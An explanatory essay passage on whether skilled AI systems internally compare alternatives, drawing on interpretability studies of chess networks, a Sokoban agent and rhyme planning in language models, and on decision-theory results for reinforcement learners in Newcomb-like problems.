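In 2009 Silas Barta asked what a good chess program would do if it weren't a CSA. He imagined one that chooses its move from the current board alone, using rules such as "if there is a bishop here and more than three pawns there, move the knight". He argued that for such rules to be any good, some other process must already have worked through many positions to find regularities in the game and express them compactly. The program would then contain the results of that earlier search.

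In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described the limiting case, a machine that can hold an hour of typed conversation because its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. The machine finds a conversation that begins with the words typed so far and prints the next line. Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because any wit in its replies would come from the programmers. It is a non-CSA however well it talks. Nobody could build it, because there are far too many conversations to write down. Barta's program is more realistic because its compact rules also cover positions that nobody considered when making them. Programs much like it now exist.

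### Grandmaster chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations, to evaluate positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move and estimated the chance of winning after it. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken about 24 years without running copies of Stockfish in parallel.

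They then trained transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, to reproduce these estimates from the position and the move alone. The largest had 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far too few to store all the estimates, which outnumbered them 57 to 1. This model solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data.

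Against people on Lichess, this network reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost games that programs would play out, ratings from the two groups aren't comparable, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network didn't choose every move in these games. It tended to drift between winning plans in overwhelming positions, so when its top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose among them. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a newer design that plays better without search and also strengthens a full engine that uses search.

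The network that estimates the chance of winning after each move is a CSA, even though it doesn't look more than one move ahead. The program goes through the legal moves, gets a number for each, and plays the move with the highest number. Salamon's definition requires a search through the would-values, but this can be a single pass down the list rather than a search through later moves.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained two other versions. One estimates the value of the position after each legal move and picks the position that is worst for the opponent, so it is a CSA too. The other learned only to name Stockfish's favourite move, which makes it the closest to Barta's program. They compared small networks of each type, with these results:

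| What the network learned to predict | Puzzles solved, training on the same games | Rating relative to the third version, training on equally many examples |
|---|---|---|
| chance of winning after each move | 83.3% | +252 |
| value of each position | 77.5% | +264 |
| Stockfish's favourite move | 65.7% | 0 |

The first version had about 30 times as many training examples in the puzzle comparison, because a typical position has about 30 legal moves. With equal numbers of examples, the two versions that score alternatives play about equally well, and both are roughly 250 rating points ahead of the third. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the third version is weaker because it was trained only on Stockfish's top move, which discards Stockfish's information about the other moves, and not because it doesn't compare alternatives. They expect that training it on Stockfish's full distribution over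 the legal moves would largely close the gap.

The third version is also harder to classify than it seems. It too produces a number for every move and plays the legal move with the highest. But each number is the probability that Stockfish would choose that move, not an estimate of what would happen if the network played it. Training a network only to name the best move does little to make it distinguish a slightly worse move from one that loses the queen. In the tests, its move rankings correlated less with Stockfish's than the first version's did (0.12 against 0.26). This seems a good reason to call the third version a non-CSA, although Salamon's definition leaves the matter open.

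### Looking ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine whose network resembles this third version. Leela searches, but its network can also play alone by giving each legal move a probability and playing the most probable one. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), training fits these probabilities to how often a search visited each move in recorded games. Since the search returns most often to promising moves, the network imitates the results of comparisons that another program has already made, which is where Barta said such a program's skill would come from.

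The network might still make comparisons of its own. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, first asked whether it represents future moves. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker network doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Leela keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. If it represents the rook's move in advance, the numbers for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

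To test this, they ran Leela on a slightly altered board and copied its internal numbers for one square into a run on the original board. On average, copying the numbers for the square where the third move would end had enough effect to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square would have lowered it only to about 37%. They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

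Finally, they trained a probe, a small separate program that reads information from a network's internal numbers. It identified the third move 92% of the time. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters did so 15% of the time, so the first probe wasn't working out the chess by itself. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz later identified more components involved in look-ahead.

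A chess network can look ahead along one line of play without considering any others. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether Leela compares different lines of play. They also picked puzzles that were especially likely to reveal look-ahead.

Lin, Jin and colleagues came closer to testing for a comparison in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). They broke down the computation in a newer Leela network into features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. In one position, White's queen could give checkmate on h7. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8% and just ahead of another queen move at 26.1%. When they copied the "enemy rook defends this square" feature onto h7, the probability of the checkmating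 move fell to 9.3%. The move's probability therefore depends on what the network represents about its consequences. The experiment resembles changing the 52 in Bob's memory, but it changes one of the grounds for the score rather than the score itself.

Lin and colleagues also listed the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. The two lists overlapped by an average of 7% overall, 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move, and 13.7% when both moves began on the same square. The network therefore seems to assess rival moves through largely separate features. This separation comes partly from the network's design, which computes each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends. The study also covered only one type of network. Still, it is the best evidence here that a network that outputs moves directly can contain something like Salamon's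 list, with scores that respond to consequences.

A network that computes the right answer may not act on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would have chosen if its computation had stopped at each of its 15 layers. In some puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not at the last. They found 8,648 of these, most involving a sacrifice, among puzzles chosen by much the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues' set. The look-ahead components still work in these positions, but the last layers rank safer moves higher. When they shifted the network's activity away from this bias toward safety, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

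Leela's network has a second output, which predicts the result of the game from a given position. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the network's chosen move. But when the network plays by its move probabilities alone, nothing makes this comparison or acts on it. The predictions then fail the last of Salamon's requirements, just as a chess program does if its user ignores the moves it prints.

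A few lines of code can turn the same forecasts into would-values by trying each legal move and playing the one with the best forecast. Ruoss and colleagues did this with a Leela network in their own tournament. The network reached a rating of 2418, compared with 2292 when it played by its move probabilities, but it took 117 milliseconds per move instead of 4 because it had to evaluate every alternative separately.

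### Plans in a box-pushing agent

The chess networks learned from programs that search, so they may well have picked up some of the same methods. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that did not learn from such a program. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million steps. It is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no separate model for predicting the effects of its moves.

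They define a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. Such an agent would be close to a CSA whose alternatives are sequences of actions.

They first trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes did much better with the network's internal numbers than with the board alone. When drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the experimenters made the agent wait five steps before its first move, which gave it extra time to compute.

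To test whether these routes affect behaviour, they built 200 puzzles in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a longer one. They added the pattern for "never step here" to the squares on the short path, and a pattern pointing towards the long path at its start. The agent then solved the puzzle by the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they altered. Patterns from untrained probes worked about 30% of the time. In similar experiments on the route of a box, success rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for untrained probes.

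The evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which it seems to sketch a route, find it blocked, and replace it with another. But their interventions overwrite the plan without changing any estimate of its worth, and a machine that followed a stored route without comparing anything would also respond to that. The equivalent experiment on Bob would be to write "ferry" where the result of its search is stored, whereas the test for a CSA is to raise the 52 to 70 and let the search run. Bush and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of agents would learn to plan in other environments, though they report some evidence from a second type of network and from a simple version of Pac-Man.

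### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In the paper's example, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model ends the second with "rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word, without much forethought.

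The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing both features and adding one for "green" changed how the line ended, but only when they intervened at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that in a test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a new word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. It also reports that the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

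Several studies in 2026 found similar effects in models that anyone can download. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen report that altering the rhyme features in the larger Qwen-3 models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is substantial, because even the largest of these models rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without interference. *Where's the Plan?* used probes and found information about the coming rhyme concentrated at the last word of the first line and at the line break, though the signal at the line break appeared only in larger models.

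Jacopin could not find a plan in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he added a rhyme word's feature at the line break, the word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end didn't change. In another test, he replaced everything the model had computed at the line break with the corresponding numbers from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He treats these results as limiting where the effect occurs, not as refuting it.

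*What's the plan?* (2026) finds some planning even in the smallest models it tests, though it is weaker there. This may be compatible with Jacopin's result, because Jacopin looked at the line break. In the 2026 study, intervening at the last word of the first line steered every model, but intervening at the line break steered only some of the larger ones.

When "rabbit" and "habit" are both active, the model has at least two candidates for the end of the line. None of these experiments found that the model assigns a payoff to either word, or showed that it picks the word with the higher payoff. "Grab it" might just activate both words by association, with the model using whichever is more strongly active. In that case, the model would be planning without being a CSA.

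### Does acting like an agent require being built like one?

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He admitted that he had no exact definition of either and mostly expected the answer to be no. But he didn't consider a giant look-up table a simple counterexample, because finding a good one might require an agent to search for it. In his longer version of the conjecture, agent-like behaviour therefore implies agent-like architecture in the program, in its history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention.

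The chess networks fit this conjecture easily because their training history includes search by Stockfish or Leela. For the same reason, they are weak evidence about whether a skilled program must itself have an agent-like architecture. The Sokoban agent is a better test because it seems to have developed a planning method without learning from a program that had one.

Alex Altair tried to make the question precise in *Towards a Formalization of the Agent Structure Problem* (2024), roughly by limiting the length of a policy's description. Look-up tables that work well in many environments are enormous, so one might hope to prove that any much shorter policy that does equally well has an agent's structure. Altair proposed this as a theorem to aim for but did not have a proof.

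Bob shows why the structure would be hard to define. If the customer pays V for a punctual parcel, then Bob should take the ferry when

(ferry's chance − bridge's chance) × (V − 20) > 30

This extends the 37.5-point rule for a payment of 100 to every price and is still far shorter than a table. A theorem about short policies would have to specify whether a policy compares alternatives if it calculates only the difference between two would-values.

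### Extracting a model of the world

Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a related result in *General agents contain world models* (2025). If an agent's chance of success is close to optimal for every goal in a large family, including long sequences of tasks, then somebody who knows only its policy can approximately calculate the environment's probabilities of moving between states. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and that every state can eventually be reached from every other. The estimates improve as the goals get longer and the agent gets closer to optimal performance. An agent that is good only at goals it can meet in a single step needn't contain a model of these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the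 theorem to the conditions in its title.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose we ask Bob to drive over the bridge on 100 clear mornings and to announce in advance whether it will arrive on time more than k times or at most k times. If Bob is good at this, it will announce "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above 70. By varying k and seeing where the announcement changes, we learn, without opening Bob's case, that the bridge gets Bob there on time on about 70% of clear mornings.

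But a machine with a card that lists the right announcement for every k would reveal the same 70%. The theorem is about policies, so it applies to any mechanism that produces a good enough one. Richens and colleagues conclude that a capable general agent must encode a world model in its internal activity, because its policy is a function of that activity. The card also encodes a model in this sense, since somebody could calculate one from it. The theorem doesn't show that the machine ever uses the model to choose an announcement.

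This is a much better version of Barta's extraction argument. An observer can learn a lot about the world from a policy that succeeds at thousands of different goals, but learns nothing new about it by assigning utilities to a pebble. Even if the machine consults a world model, the model only gives the probable results of each action. To compare alternatives, a CSA also has to value those results and act on the values. A CSA doesn't need a world model either, since a program can learn a value for each action from reward alone.

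### The decision theory of a habit

A system without would-values doesn't apply a decision theory, but its learned choices may match those of one. In *Doing What Has Worked Well in the Past Leads to Evidential Decision Theory* (2018), Caspar Oesterheld considered a learner that repeats whatever has brought it the highest average reward. Suppose it plays Newcomb's problem thousands of times against a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Taking one box earns an average of $990,000 and taking both earns $11,000, so it learns to take one. These averages are the values that EDT assigns, and the learner arrives at them without modeling cause and effect.

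A learner also has to try both options, usually by choosing at random now and then, and a predictor might not foresee the random choices. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies problems in which the environment responds to the learner's policy but not to each random choice. For example, if the learner takes one box 90% of the time, the predictor might fill the opaque box 90% of the time, independently of what the learner does in that round.

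| How often the learner takes one box | Average for one box | Average for both boxes | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |

In every row, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one. A learner that stores these averages and favours the action with the higher one will therefore take both boxes more and more often, even though its income keeps falling. Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if it includes only actions that are best given that the learner has that policy. They proved that such learners can settle only on ratifiable policies, and the only one here is to take both boxes, as CDT recommends. In some other problems, the learner normally can't settle on any policy.

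The learner forms different habits with the two predictors because only one of them can foresee its random choices. If the predictor can't foresee them, they serve as a randomised experiment from which a CDT agent could learn its would-values. If it can, taking one box is correlated with the box being full even on the random rounds, and the learner picks up this correlation, which is the one EDT uses.

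Learners that adjust a policy directly don't store a value for each action. A common method makes an action more likely when the reward that followed it was higher than usual, and less likely when it was lower. On average, the adjustment is towards whichever action earns more under the current policy. With the second predictor, this method also drifts towards taking both boxes.

The learner gets a different result if it follows one policy for many rounds, tries a slightly altered policy for the same number of rounds, and keeps whichever earned more. It then compares figures in the last column of the table. Taking one box one percentage point more often raises its average income by $9,990, so it ends up always taking one box, as an agent using UDT would. Omega's selection of hitchhikers in Barta's desert is similar because it keeps or discards whole dispositions.

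After training, the learner that stores averages is still a CSA, but the learners that adjusted a policy may have kept only a tendency to take one box or both. With the second predictor, the learner that stores averages and the one that adjusts its policy after each action end up taking both boxes, although only the first compares anything when it chooses.
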